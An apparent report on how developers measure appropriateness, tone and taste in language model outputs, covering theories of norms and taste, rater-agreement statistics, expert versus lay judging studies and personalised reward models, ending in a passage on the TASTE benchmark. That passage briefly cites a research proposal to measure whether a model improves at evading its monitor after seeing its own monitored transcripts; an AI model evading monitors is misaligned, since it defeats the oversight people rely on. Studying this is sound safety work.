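# Measuring appropriateness, tone and taste in language model outputs

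## What appropriateness, tone and taste mean, and what measuring them requires

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to write more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some of what they write can be marked right or wrong, such as a sum or code that has to pass tests. There is no answer key for a condolence letter, a refusal or a short story, but people still judge them as fitting or rude, warm or cold, good or merely competent. Developers want these judgements as numbers so that they can compare versions of a model and use the scores in training. The usual training methods push a model towards whatever outputs score well, so a score that measures the wrong thing will push it the wrong way.

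In this report, appropriateness is how well a response fits what people expect in a given situation, role and relationship. Tone is the attitude a text conveys to its reader, such as warmth, formality or condescension, apart from its factual content. Cultural fit is appropriateness by the norms of a particular society or language community. Taste is a judge's ability to tell better work from worse where no rule or answer key settles the matter. A preference is a recorded choice of one output over another, whatever the reason.

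Suppose a woman writes to a phone company that her father died last week and she needs to close his account. One reply lists the right documents and the right date for the last bill, but its tone is terrible because it opens with "Thanks for reaching out!" and a smiling emoji. A second reply is gentle, but the agent asks how he died and offers to stay in touch. This would be fine from a friend but is intrusive from a phone company, so the reply gets the tone right and fails on appropriateness. In a third, the agent promises to pray for her father's soul, which is ordinary courtesy in some communities and an imposition in others.

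The fourth reply avoids all of this. It is brief, kind and correct, but it consists of stock phrases like "during this difficult time". A good editor would cut those phrases and move what she most needs to know, that no more bills will come, into the first line. A rater who checks only for appropriateness will give the edited and unedited versions the same mark, because the difference between them is a matter of taste.

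### Appropriateness as a completed pattern

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, present a general theory that is mainly about people and secondarily about machines. They describe appropriateness as a guide to action that prescribes some conduct, dress and speech and rules out other kinds. It depends on role, so what suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a customer-service representative. It also depends on relationship, because friends settle things by their own history, such as taking turns to pay for dinner, while strangers have only general norms to go on.

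*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, March 2026) extends the group's earlier account. The theory has to explain five facts about norms. Norms vary with the situation, the role and the culture. Their content is largely arbitrary, like black clothes at funerals. People mostly follow them without thinking. They can change quickly. Social approval and disapproval keep them in place. The theory calls these sanctions, and they range from a frown to a prison sentence.

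The proposed mechanism is pattern completion, which is how a language model continues a text. A person takes in the situation, recalls whatever seems relevant, in effect predicts what someone like them would do, and does it. Formally, the action is a sample from p(action | observation, z1, ..., zK), where p is a network trained by life in a culture and the z's are the memories and thoughts that have come to mind so far. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, Alice is hungry, sees an apple and a banana, remembers that she likes apples, and eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana instead. If the choice is between an apple and a plate, she doesn't need to recall that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is in the network itself. On this view, an employee answering the bereaved customer would hardly reason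 at all, because the situation would bring a way of writing to mind.

Economists' standard models take a person's tastes as given and have the person pick the option with the highest value. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, people don't maximise anything, and their tastes come from culture, company and memory. Someone who likes rock music now may like electronic music later, and the change wouldn't mean that a fixed preference had been measured wrongly. It is doubtful that this theory is simpler, as Leibo and colleagues claim. It needs only one mechanism and no list of preferences supplied from outside, but it assumes a network that has absorbed a whole culture, which is a large assumption. It also rules out very little, since almost any behaviour could be the likely completion of some pattern. Even so, a recorded choice belongs to a moment and a setting, and a tester who treats it as a permanent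 fact about the chooser is making an extra assumption.

The theory also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they cannot state even though members of a culture agree on the cases. How close to stand to someone in conversation is an implicit norm. If much of tact is implicit, written scoring criteria will cover the part that people can put into words (no emoji, no questions about the cause of death) and miss the rest, which raters recognise only when they see it. Norms are also arbitrary, so evaluators cannot deduce them from first principles. They have to ask the community, and ask again later because norms can change. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group.

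*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether completing patterns is enough for a language model to find a norm. A small model, the newcomer, joined two others in debating hard exam questions. The two insiders followed an invented rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and replied only "No response." whenever the newcomer broke it. The newcomer had a reason to learn the rule, because seeing the insiders' reasoning raised its accuracy. Across 48 such rules, newcomers with only a record of past debates mostly failed. Adding a separate step to infer the norm and edit the newcomer's message helped a good deal, though more for some kinds of rule than others.

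Wynn and colleagues then gave individual insiders personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied those as well, and the models that followed the true rule best also copied the most quirks. In a last round, the researchers capped answers at 200 words and chose quirks that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in earlier studies cut back on pointless copying when it had a downside for them. The models did not cut back, and for nearly all of them both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply.

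This result is some evidence against the conjecture of Leibo and colleagues that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms by watching what the group sanctions. It does not refute the theory, because the subjects were models, the rules were odd, and all the learning happened through prompts, whereas the theory places implicit norms in the slowly trained network. But it shows that a model can imitate a community fluently without grasping what the community requires. A test of appropriateness therefore needs cases where the usual habits give the wrong reply, such as when a customer writes that she wants the form and no condolences.

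### Hume's standard of taste

Communities enforce manners, so a tester can at least look for what they enforce. Taste may seem to offer nothing to look for. The philosopher David Hume presents this objection in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before answering it. According to this objection, an opinion can be wrong because it refers to a fact beyond itself, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem are all correct.

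Hume first replies that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet of the previous century, level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People believe that all tastes are equal only when the works are close in quality. He then uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's feeling could be better than another's. Two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other finds it good apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Although the pleasure was in the tasters, the leather and iron were in the wine, and each man had detected one of them when the others detected neither.

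That is one reason to want more than one judge. Hume defines the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of people who combine good sense with fine perception, long practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He thinks such people are rare and most readers lack at least one of these qualities. Someone without practice can say at most that a work is good or bad overall, and someone who has nothing to compare it with will admire even the coarsest work.

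Philosophers have often accused Hume of arguing in a circle, by defining good works as the ones good judges admire and good judges as the ones who admire good works. His way out is that we can examine a judge without ranking any works. Whether a person has practised, is free of bias, or can pick a faint ingredient out of a mixture is, Hume writes, a question "of fact, not of sentiment", though people may dispute it as they dispute other facts. This suggests testing raters by planting known flaws in some texts and seeing who finds them. Such a test shows whether raters notice a flaw, but not whether they know how much it matters.

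*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that Hume's essay contains a second standard beside the joint verdict, the general rules of art. The modern counterparts are a panel of experts and a sheet of written criteria. Hume is fairly clear that the rules should give way to the verdict, because they only generalise from what has pleased people over time. If a work pleases through something the rules condemn, the rules are wrong. He also warns that critics can agree on general terms while meaning different things by them, which is a problem for anyone who drafts criteria. All critics applaud elegance and simplicity in writing and blame coldness, but the agreement vanishes when they discuss particular works.

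Hume thinks even perfect judges would sometimes disagree, through no fault of their own, because they differ in temperament and in the customs of their time and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between these preferences.

### A present-day sceptic and a reply

In her essay *Why We Like Things* (*Asterisk*, August 2026), Celine Nguyen says she thinks technology companies misunderstand taste. Founders and investors now praise it as the skill that automation will leave to people, and they treat it as measurable, or at least hierarchical, like pay. Nguyen, who has worked as a product designer, objects that if optimal taste existed, people could acquire it by working through a list of prizewinning novels. Much of her own taste came from elsewhere, and she orders cardamom pastries, for example, because a former girlfriend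 baked them.

Her more damaging point is that "good taste" keeps changing, because a backlash usually follows once a preference becomes dominant. A taste that everyone shared would also leave nothing to discuss. Nguyen borrows from Hannah Arendt and Immanuel Kant the idea that a judgement of taste is an attempt to win other people's agreement, which no proof can compel. On this account, people refine their taste by explaining it to each other. A fixed set of test items with stored verdicts would record the taste of one period and leave out the explanations.

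The best reply to her essay is an earlier argument by the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2021), who argues that good taste exists because denying it leads to a false conclusion. If there were no good taste, there would be no good art, since anyone who reliably picked the better art would have better taste. If there were no good art, nobody could be good at making it, and no painter would be better than a randomly chosen eight-year-old, which is false. Graham also answers the objection that beauty is only in people's heads. He points out that a vaccine's effectiveness depends on the bodies it enters, yet doctors still speak of effective vaccines. Objectivity is a matter of degree and depends on how much the people affected have in common.

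Graham's argument doesn't give benchmark builders a complete ranking. He holds that works of art have only a partial order, meaning that in some pairs one work is better and in others neither is. He also says that a simple vote can't find this order, because fame and other extraneous things sway most people. His test of taste asks people to choose among works by artists they have never seen, but it needs someone who already knows which work is better, which brings back Hume's problem of finding the judges. A benchmark could still try to measure a partial order. Nguyen has good reasons for opposing a league table of taste, but they don't count against the claim that some drafts are worse than others. She makes such comparisons herself when she writes that Claude Opus 4.8 has yet to produce a story she enjoys more than Lydia Davis's.

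People disagree about taste partly because they mean different things by good art. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste* distinguishes eight such meanings, including immediate delight, novelty, command of a tradition, passing fashion and political message. Two raters may disagree about a poem because one is scoring delight and the other novelty. The same essay describes an imaginary restaurant critic who eats blindfolded, gets each dish several times without being told, and loses the job if the repeat scores don't match. Such a test would miss much of what people value in art, especially context, but it is easy to run on short, anonymous pieces of text.

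### From a quality to a score

Nobody can observe tact directly, so developers represent it with a number. Construct validity is the degree to which such a number supports claims about the quality it stands for. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, where a test's results can't be checked against the trait itself. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. They break a benchmark into a chain: a phenomenon, a task meant to bring it out, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the result.

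The phone company might test tact towards grieving customers (the phenomenon) by having the model answer 200 invented letters (the task) and calculating the share of replies that raters mark as acceptable (the metric). It might then claim that the model is tactful. Each step from phenomenon to claim can fail. If all the letters are in English and all the writers are sad, the test lacks content validity because it leaves out much of what tact involves. If real customers complain as often about a model with a higher score as about one with a lower score, the test lacks predictive validity. If the score rises whenever replies get longer, the test has poor discriminant validity because it tracks something other than tact. Comparing its scores with those from a rule that only counts words would reveal this.

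Such gaps are common. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The most common metric was exact matching against a stored answer, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least partly, but it can't assess writing such as a condolence letter. Language models were used as judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and human ratings in 13.0%.

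### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

The simplest measure is a rating, say from 1 to 5, but people use the scale differently, so one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. A rubric, meaning written criteria with described score levels, reduces these differences by defining each score as far as words can. A pairwise comparison avoids the scale by having the rater pick the better of two outputs. Guessing is therefore right half the time, and the comparison cannot show that both outputs are bad. A developer can also use a model judge, a language model that does any of these tasks in a person's place.

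Comparisons yield a heap of wins and losses, and the usual way to turn them into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths. Equal strengths give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Software searches for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. If A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B beat C in 73 of 100, A's strength is about 1 above B's and B's is about 1 above C's, so the formula predicts that A would beat C in about 88 of 100, even if no one has compared them.

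A reward model is trained on human preferences to take a text and output a strength. In the common design, training lowers −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all the recorded pairs. Developers use reward models to train other models because they can score text that no person has seen.

All this assumes that the outputs lie along a single line from worse to better. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* describes liking as a space of many dimensions, in which one listener responds to tempo and another to melody or to the musician's skill. Suppose half of all readers strongly prefer a terse reply and half strongly prefer a warm one. The formula assigns the two replies equal strength, as it would if no reader had a preference. Or suppose one reader ranks three replies terse, warm, funny, a second ranks them warm, funny, terse, and a third ranks them funny, terse, warm. Terse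 beats warm, warm beats funny, and funny beats terse, each by two to one, so the fitted strengths are again equal. The strengths also don't show why people chose as they did, and in votes from the general public the reason is often not taste.

### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting any of these scores, a developer will want to know whether two people looking at the same reply reach the same verdict. The raw percentage of matches is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Take two raters who each call 90% of replies appropriate. If they decided at random, at those rates, they would both say "appropriate" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "inappropriate" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and so agree on 82% of replies. Suppose that they in fact agree on 86 replies out of 100:

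| | Rater 2: appropriate | Rater 2: inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: appropriate | 83 | 7 |
| Rater 1: inappropriate | 7 | 3 |

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The low figure seems fair here because the bad replies are the ones that matter, and both raters flagged only 3 of the 17 that at least one of them flagged. Some statisticians, though, think kappa is too harsh when categories are this lopsided. If each rater had called half the replies appropriate, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

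Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is calculated from disagreement instead: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the table above, it is 0.23. Its advantages are that it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5 on an ordered scale.

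Published kappa values need careful comparison because versions of kappa define chance agreement differently. The Brennan-Prediger version assumes that a guessing rater picks each category equally often. For the table above, this makes chance agreement 50% and kappa 0.72, compared with 0.22 for Cohen's kappa. Bean and colleagues used the Brennan-Prediger version to measure agreement among their own reviewers, and it averaged 0.524 on 46 papers that they reviewed twice. These reviewers were experts applying a detailed codebook to published papers, rather than readers judging whether a sentence is cold.

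Raters may disagree because they are careless or because their views differ. Asking the same people twice helps to separate the two. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* treats each rater's consistency with their own earlier answers as the ceiling on how far different raters could agree. When raters judged the gender of unfamiliar faces, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.87, and different people's answers at 0.79, close to the ceiling. When they judged how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. So people held fairly steady views about dominance that others only partly shared. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* divides aesthetic judgement into shared taste, which people have in common, and private taste, which they do not. It finds that beauty depends partly on the object and partly on the beholder.

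Averaging ratings hides differences in individual taste. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, researchers repeatedly split beauty ratings of a set of images into two random halves, and the average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.976. Yet one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. Both figures can hold because individual differences cancel out in a large group. When individuals' ratings correlate at 0.40, the averages from two groups of sixty people correlate at about 0.98, but either average is still a poor guide to what another person will like.

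## Choosing whose judgement counts

The phone company could ask its customers, professional editors or the bereaved woman herself whether the letter about the closed account is any good. These judges will often disagree, so the choice of judge partly determines what the score means.

Customers are the best judges of appropriateness and tone, because both depend on how a letter strikes the people who get it. If most customers find a letter cold, an editor who finds it warm has misjudged its effect. For cultural fit, the customers must come from the society in question. Customers are also cheap to hire as judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paid general readers about $15 an hour and trained writers $75 for every ten comparisons of writing quality.

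Hume argued that practice and comparison make someone a better judge, and the same argument favours using editors. Most customers have read few letters of this kind, so stock phrases bother them less than they would an editor. Editors can also explain their verdicts in terms a developer can act on. But every profession has its own habits, and editors may admire some things that do nothing for the reader.

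The letter is for the woman alone, and neither customers nor editors can say for certain what she would prefer. Because there is only one letter, the company can't find out in advance. But if a scientist uses an assistant every day to suggest research topics, that scientist's taste may be the only one that matters, provided the assistant can learn it from as many ratings as a busy person will give.

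### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the first two groups. They had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages per author. Judges compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing which was which, and picked the better written. In a separate task they picked the one closer to the imitated author's style. Three of the writers and about 20 of the 516 college-educated general readers judged each pair. No writer judged their own work.

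In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works.

| | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
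| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI excerpt, but these ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. The study divides the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human excerpt wins. Since one wins whenever the other loses, this squares the ordinary odds. A 74% win rate, for example, means odds of about 2.85 to 1, which become a ratio of about 8.1 when squared. The shares for the fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates, and those for the prompted models come from the same arithmetic. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' first verdict as a six- to eight-fold preference for human work, but the writers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

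The disagreement matters even when it isn't overstated. A developer who asked only the general readers would have concluded that the prompted models wrote better than trained writers, while one who asked only the writers would have concluded that the models lost badly.

After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, though the general readers still did so by a wider margin. Part of the reason seems to be that fine-tuning removed typical features of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the more machine-like Pangram rated an excerpt, the less often the writers chose it, whereas the general readers did not mark such text down. Clichés explained 16.4% of that link among the writers, and almost none of it after fine-tuning. Most of the writers' dislike is therefore unexplained, but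 their preference for the fine-tuned excerpts shows that they were not simply against machines.

The writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 for the writers and 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers tended to prefer AI text overall but hardly agreed on in which pairs it was better. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, though careless reading would produce the same figure.

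General readers' slight preference for the AI passages is probably real. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, close to the 57% in this study. The verdicts on particular models are out of date, and short imitations of famous authors are an unusual kind of writing. The study is better evidence that the choice of panel can reverse a result than that either panel is right.

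### Where professionals agree with each other

A kappa of 0.41 still leaves a good deal of disagreement among experts. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreement reflects taste and that evaluators should stop treating it as error. They recruited 28 freelance professionals from 13 countries to judge AI output for 93 prompts. All the work was visual: advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps.

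For each prompt, a professional compared the outputs of four models two at a time, then rated each output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (whether it followed the brief), usability (whether it would work in a real campaign) and visual appeal. The prompts covered three stages of each kind of job: finding a direction, making a mockup and refining it. This produced 5,940 pairwise judgements, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments.

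Hopkins and colleagues expected raters to agree most on prompt adherence, because they can check it, and least on visual appeal. They report that the results matched, and write in their abstract that professionals converge on verifiable matters such as technical correctness and diverge on matters of taste.

The paper's tables don't establish that professionals agree more about the brief than about looks, because the paper gives no agreement figures by criterion, apart from one chart of how the spread varies. Its main agreement table lists 60 values of Krippendorff's alpha, one for each model at each stage of each kind of work. The median is about 0.14, and only one value is above 0.6. Twelve are negative, meaning less agreement than chance would give. These figures may understate agreement, because each covers a few outputs from a single model, and alpha tends to be low when the items rated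 are similar.

The paper also reports Kendall's W, which measures agreement between raters' rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 at the first stage to 0.549 at the last, while the share of comments about typography rose from 3% to about 34%. For landing pages, W fell from 0.484 to 0.333. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the rise to attention moving to things people can check, and the fall to every model's page becoming good enough for taste to decide between them. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that allows both could fit almost any pattern.

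The abstract's claim that no model excelled at every stage also fits the tables badly. For brand images, the main table shows Gemini 3 Image leading at all three stages. Only a separate chart, with different win rates, puts GPT Image 1.5 ahead at the first stage. Hopkins and colleagues released their data, so anyone can try to calculate the missing agreement figures, but the files contain only 3,174 of the 5,940 comparisons.

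None of these numbers applies directly to text. A designer sees a broken layout at a glance, but a flaw in a letter may only show on a second reading, and many raters won't read it twice. The distinction between following the brief and being attractive still applies. Raters can check whether a letter states the date of the last bill, but they can't check in the same way whether it is graceful.

The professionals' comments also suggest that they first ruled out unusable outputs, then ranked the rest by prompt adherence, and used visual appeal to decide close contests. The same order may apply to letters. If it does, raters will disagree about taste mostly when drafts are already acceptable, so a test that includes many bad drafts will make raters seem to agree about taste more than they do.

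The limited evidence from text is mixed. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, closeness to an author's style was easier to check than quality, because readers had the author's original passage in front of them. The writers agreed more about style than about quality when the AI excerpts came from prompting (kappa 0.58 against 0.41), but less when they came from fine-tuned models (0.54 against 0.67).

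### Whether to average disagreement away

Dataset builders usually collect several verdicts on each item and keep the majority verdict. Raters get tired and misread instructions, and combining their verdicts cancels many of their mistakes. A single verdict is also practical, because a company can send only one version of a letter and most training methods need one score.

The majority's judgement may not hold for everyone else. Suppose seven in ten customers find "he is at peace now" comforting, and three in ten, who don't believe in an afterlife, find it presumptuous. The majority label is "appropriate". A company whose model uses the phrase will then offend almost a third of its bereaved customers, and its scores won't show it. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, that labels and training methods built on the majority view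 push models towards a single perspective and hide those of minorities.

They don't conclude that all disagreement should be kept, since some of it is plain error. Some comes from what they call ambiguity, where the rater lacks information. For example, whether a slur is hateful can depend on whether the writer belongs to the group it names. The rest is "polyphony", where the meaning is clear but people hold different valid views. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech.

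A developer should discard errors and resolve ambiguity by adding context, because raters who see a reply without the customer's message will each imagine a different customer. For polyphony, the developer should record who holds each view, or at least how many raters do. A single round of labels can't show which case applies. Asking the same raters again exposes carelessness, adding context removes ambiguity, and discussion can clear up misunderstandings. Any disagreement that remains after these steps is probably a matter of taste.

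Khurana and colleagues set out seven things to test in a model that deals with subjective questions. It should recognise that a question is subjective, which kind of subjectivity is involved, and what causes it. It should predict people's judgements, get their proportions right, and represent every perspective, including those of minorities. It should also convey all this without becoming tiresome to use. In the 64 papers they examined, researchers mostly tested prediction. None explicitly tested whether a model can tell ambiguity from polyphony, and none studied how to present disagreement to users. A single author classified each paper, so the survey is only a rough guide, but these gaps are large.

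The last two requirements are also in tension. A reply that covers every view will be long and dull, and Khurana and colleagues leave open how much weight to give an opinion that only one person holds. Anyone who wants to preserve disagreement has to choose how many people must hold a view before it counts. Averaging sets that threshold at half the raters, which is convenient but no better justified than other thresholds.

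Law is a useful test because lawyers train for years and still disagree about quality. Guha's *LegalBench2* presents a benchmark based on the premise that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two pieces of legal work is better. The tasks come from litigation, transactions, legal aid and other areas, and several attorneys rank the responses to each task by comparing them in pairs. One aim is to produce a separate leaderboard for each attorney, so that a lawyer who likes short memos could look up the models that suit that taste.

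LegalBench V2's own illustration does not show reasonable disagreement. Its web page contrasts two summaries of a court ruling, written for a litigator. One puts the court's decision after two paragraphs of procedural history and omits the limits that the court placed on it. The other opens with the decision and includes the limits. Few litigators would choose the first. The page also mentions a contract clause that is technically correct but doesn't suit the client's tolerance for risk. Two lawyers could easily differ about that clause, but in Khurana and colleagues' terms this would be ambiguity, because telling both lawyers who the client is might settle it.

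In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often lawyers agree. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers took part in judging them. When a lawyer compared answers from two levels, they made the same choice as most other lawyers 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

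It is hard to say how much of the remaining third is taste. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the answers, so some mismatches must come from differences between the versions. Some matches may come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to reverse which was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. That isn't necessarily a bias, since careful legal work often takes more words, but two lawyers who both reward length will agree even if they share no finer judgement.

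Experts agree much more on some legal questions. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Stone, Salinas and colleagues had sixteen American law professors write answers to 40 questions from contracts courses. The professors also judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers, and preferred the AI answers 75.33% of the time on average. This preference was consistent across the professors, and Stone and colleagues conclude that it reflects shared professional standards. A student's short question about contracts probably comes closer to having a right answer than a question about litigation strategy does. So benchmark designers should measure disagreement on each task before deciding whether to preserve it.

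### Models of one person's taste

A developer who keeps each rater's verdicts separate can try to predict that rater's next verdict. Demographic traits such as age or nationality predict individual preferences poorly, so the prediction has to come from the person's own choices. Two projects from 2026 tried this with research ideas.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers each rate the same 2,000 AI-generated ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings for 320 of the requests. They then used the other 80 requests to test how often each model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as its researcher had.

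| | Reward model trained on own ratings | Reward model trained on the other researcher's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% |

About 1,600 ratings therefore produced an advantage of 1.9 points for one researcher and 5.3 for the other. These figures may be too high, because Gu and colleagues also used the 80 test requests to select the best version of each reward model. They did not train a model on both researchers' ratings together, so the gain over a properly shared model is unknown. It could well be smaller, since a shared model would have had twice as many ratings.

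Most of what the reward models learned about one researcher evidently applied to the other too. The two may share similar taste. But the five ideas for each request came from five language models of very different strength, so a reward model that had only learned to spot ideas from the stronger ones might predict anybody's ratings fairly well. Gu and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings from three language models, and these predicted the two researchers' judgements less accurately, at 45.8% to 67.1%. Part of that gap may come from differences in the rating scales and in what the reward models were given to read.

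Gu and colleagues then used each researcher's reward model to train a small language model to produce ideas that researcher would like. One researcher preferred these ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce 19 or more out of 30 about one time in ten. Neither researcher compared the ideas tailored to them with those tailored to the other, which would have tested directly whether the tailoring worked.

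Few people will rate 2,000 of anything. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms for only 15 pairwise comparisons each, plus ten more for testing. With so little to go on, they start from a shared model and adjust it. A language model first scores every research proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and parsimony. The preference for proposal A over proposal B is then

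U = w · x + r

where x lists the differences between A's scores and B's, w says how much each criterion counts, and r is the total effect of conditional rules that apply only to some proposals. If U is positive, the model predicts that the researcher will choose A. Everyone begins with the same weights and rules. A researcher's 15 comparisons then shift the weights, and can add personal rules if these improve predictions on comparisons held back from the fitting.

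The hindsight in the title is used to train the shared part. A "teacher" model is given evidence of what became of each proposal, such as later papers and citations, and uses it to correct the scoring criteria and the rules. The finished system is given only what was known when the proposal was written. The shared preferences came from a panel of language models with access to the same later evidence, so they are a machine's estimate of scientific opinion.

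In the test, a prediction counted as correct only if it stayed right when the two proposals swapped places, and comparisons counted for more when the researcher felt confident about them. The shared model scored 0.680 using no information about the individual. Adjusting the weights gave 0.679, and adding personal rules gave 0.693. The test had only 70 comparisons, so the gain from personalising amounts to about one comparison.

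The shared model also beat all eight rival personalisation methods that Fan and colleagues tried, which scored between 0.419 and 0.642. Some of these put the researcher's past choices into a language model's prompt. Personal feedback helped more when the starting point was worse. With a weaker language model, the score rose from 0.538 before any feedback to 0.648 after 13 comparisons, then fell to 0.613 after 15.

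In a separate trial, 20 researchers used a system that mixed proposals from the personalised model with proposals from a language model that had their history in its prompt. In direct comparisons that did not end in a tie, the researchers engaged more with the personalised model's choice 68.4% of the time. The shared model was not part of that comparison, so the trial does not show how much of the success came from knowing the individual.

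The seven researchers didn't all have the same taste, even though the average gain was small. Two of them made opposite choices on some pairs, and a shared model can't predict both correctly. The full model predicted more of these conflicting choices correctly than the version that only adjusted the weights. Personalising may therefore help someone with unusual preferences a good deal and someone with ordinary ones only a little, but finding out would take many more than ten test comparisons per person.

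## Collecting expert judgements and checking that they agree

A developer who tests a model's taste against experts needs an answer key based on the experts' judgements. If two experts who read the same pair of drafts choose differently half the time, the key is close to random and no model can do well on it. The developer can try to reduce disagreement by letting the experts talk to each other and by keeping only the verdicts they feel sure of. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) describes a test built with both methods, in enough detail to check what each one achieved.

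TASTE covers AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Researchers in this field must choose between projects long before anyone can know how they will turn out. Some other tests of research taste use later citations as the answer key, but TASTE uses only researchers' opinions.

### Building the test

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards from each proposal to questions that might have prompted it, added some questions of their own, and kept 45. One was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers never thought of. Claude then wrote 80 proposals for each question. For the question about attacks, one proposal was to show a model transcripts of its own earlier runs under a monitor and measure whether it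 gets better at evading the monitor.

A model grader cut the 80 proposals to 20, and an AI agent, with some human feedback, picked three for variety and resemblance to the human-written proposals. That left 135 proposals of a few hundred words each. This selection may make the test harder for models than for people. Claude had already removed the proposals it rated weak, so the remaining differences were more likely to be ones that a similar model can't detect.

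Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. Each worked alone at first, scoring a question's three proposals from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 meant something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. The instructions were to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, since all of them answered it well enough, and to focus on the ideas rather than just pick out text that sounded like a language model.

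The four researchers then split into two pairs. Partners discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, but they didn't have to agree. Solo scoring took 90 minutes for every five questions and discussion took another 60, or ten minutes per proposal in total.

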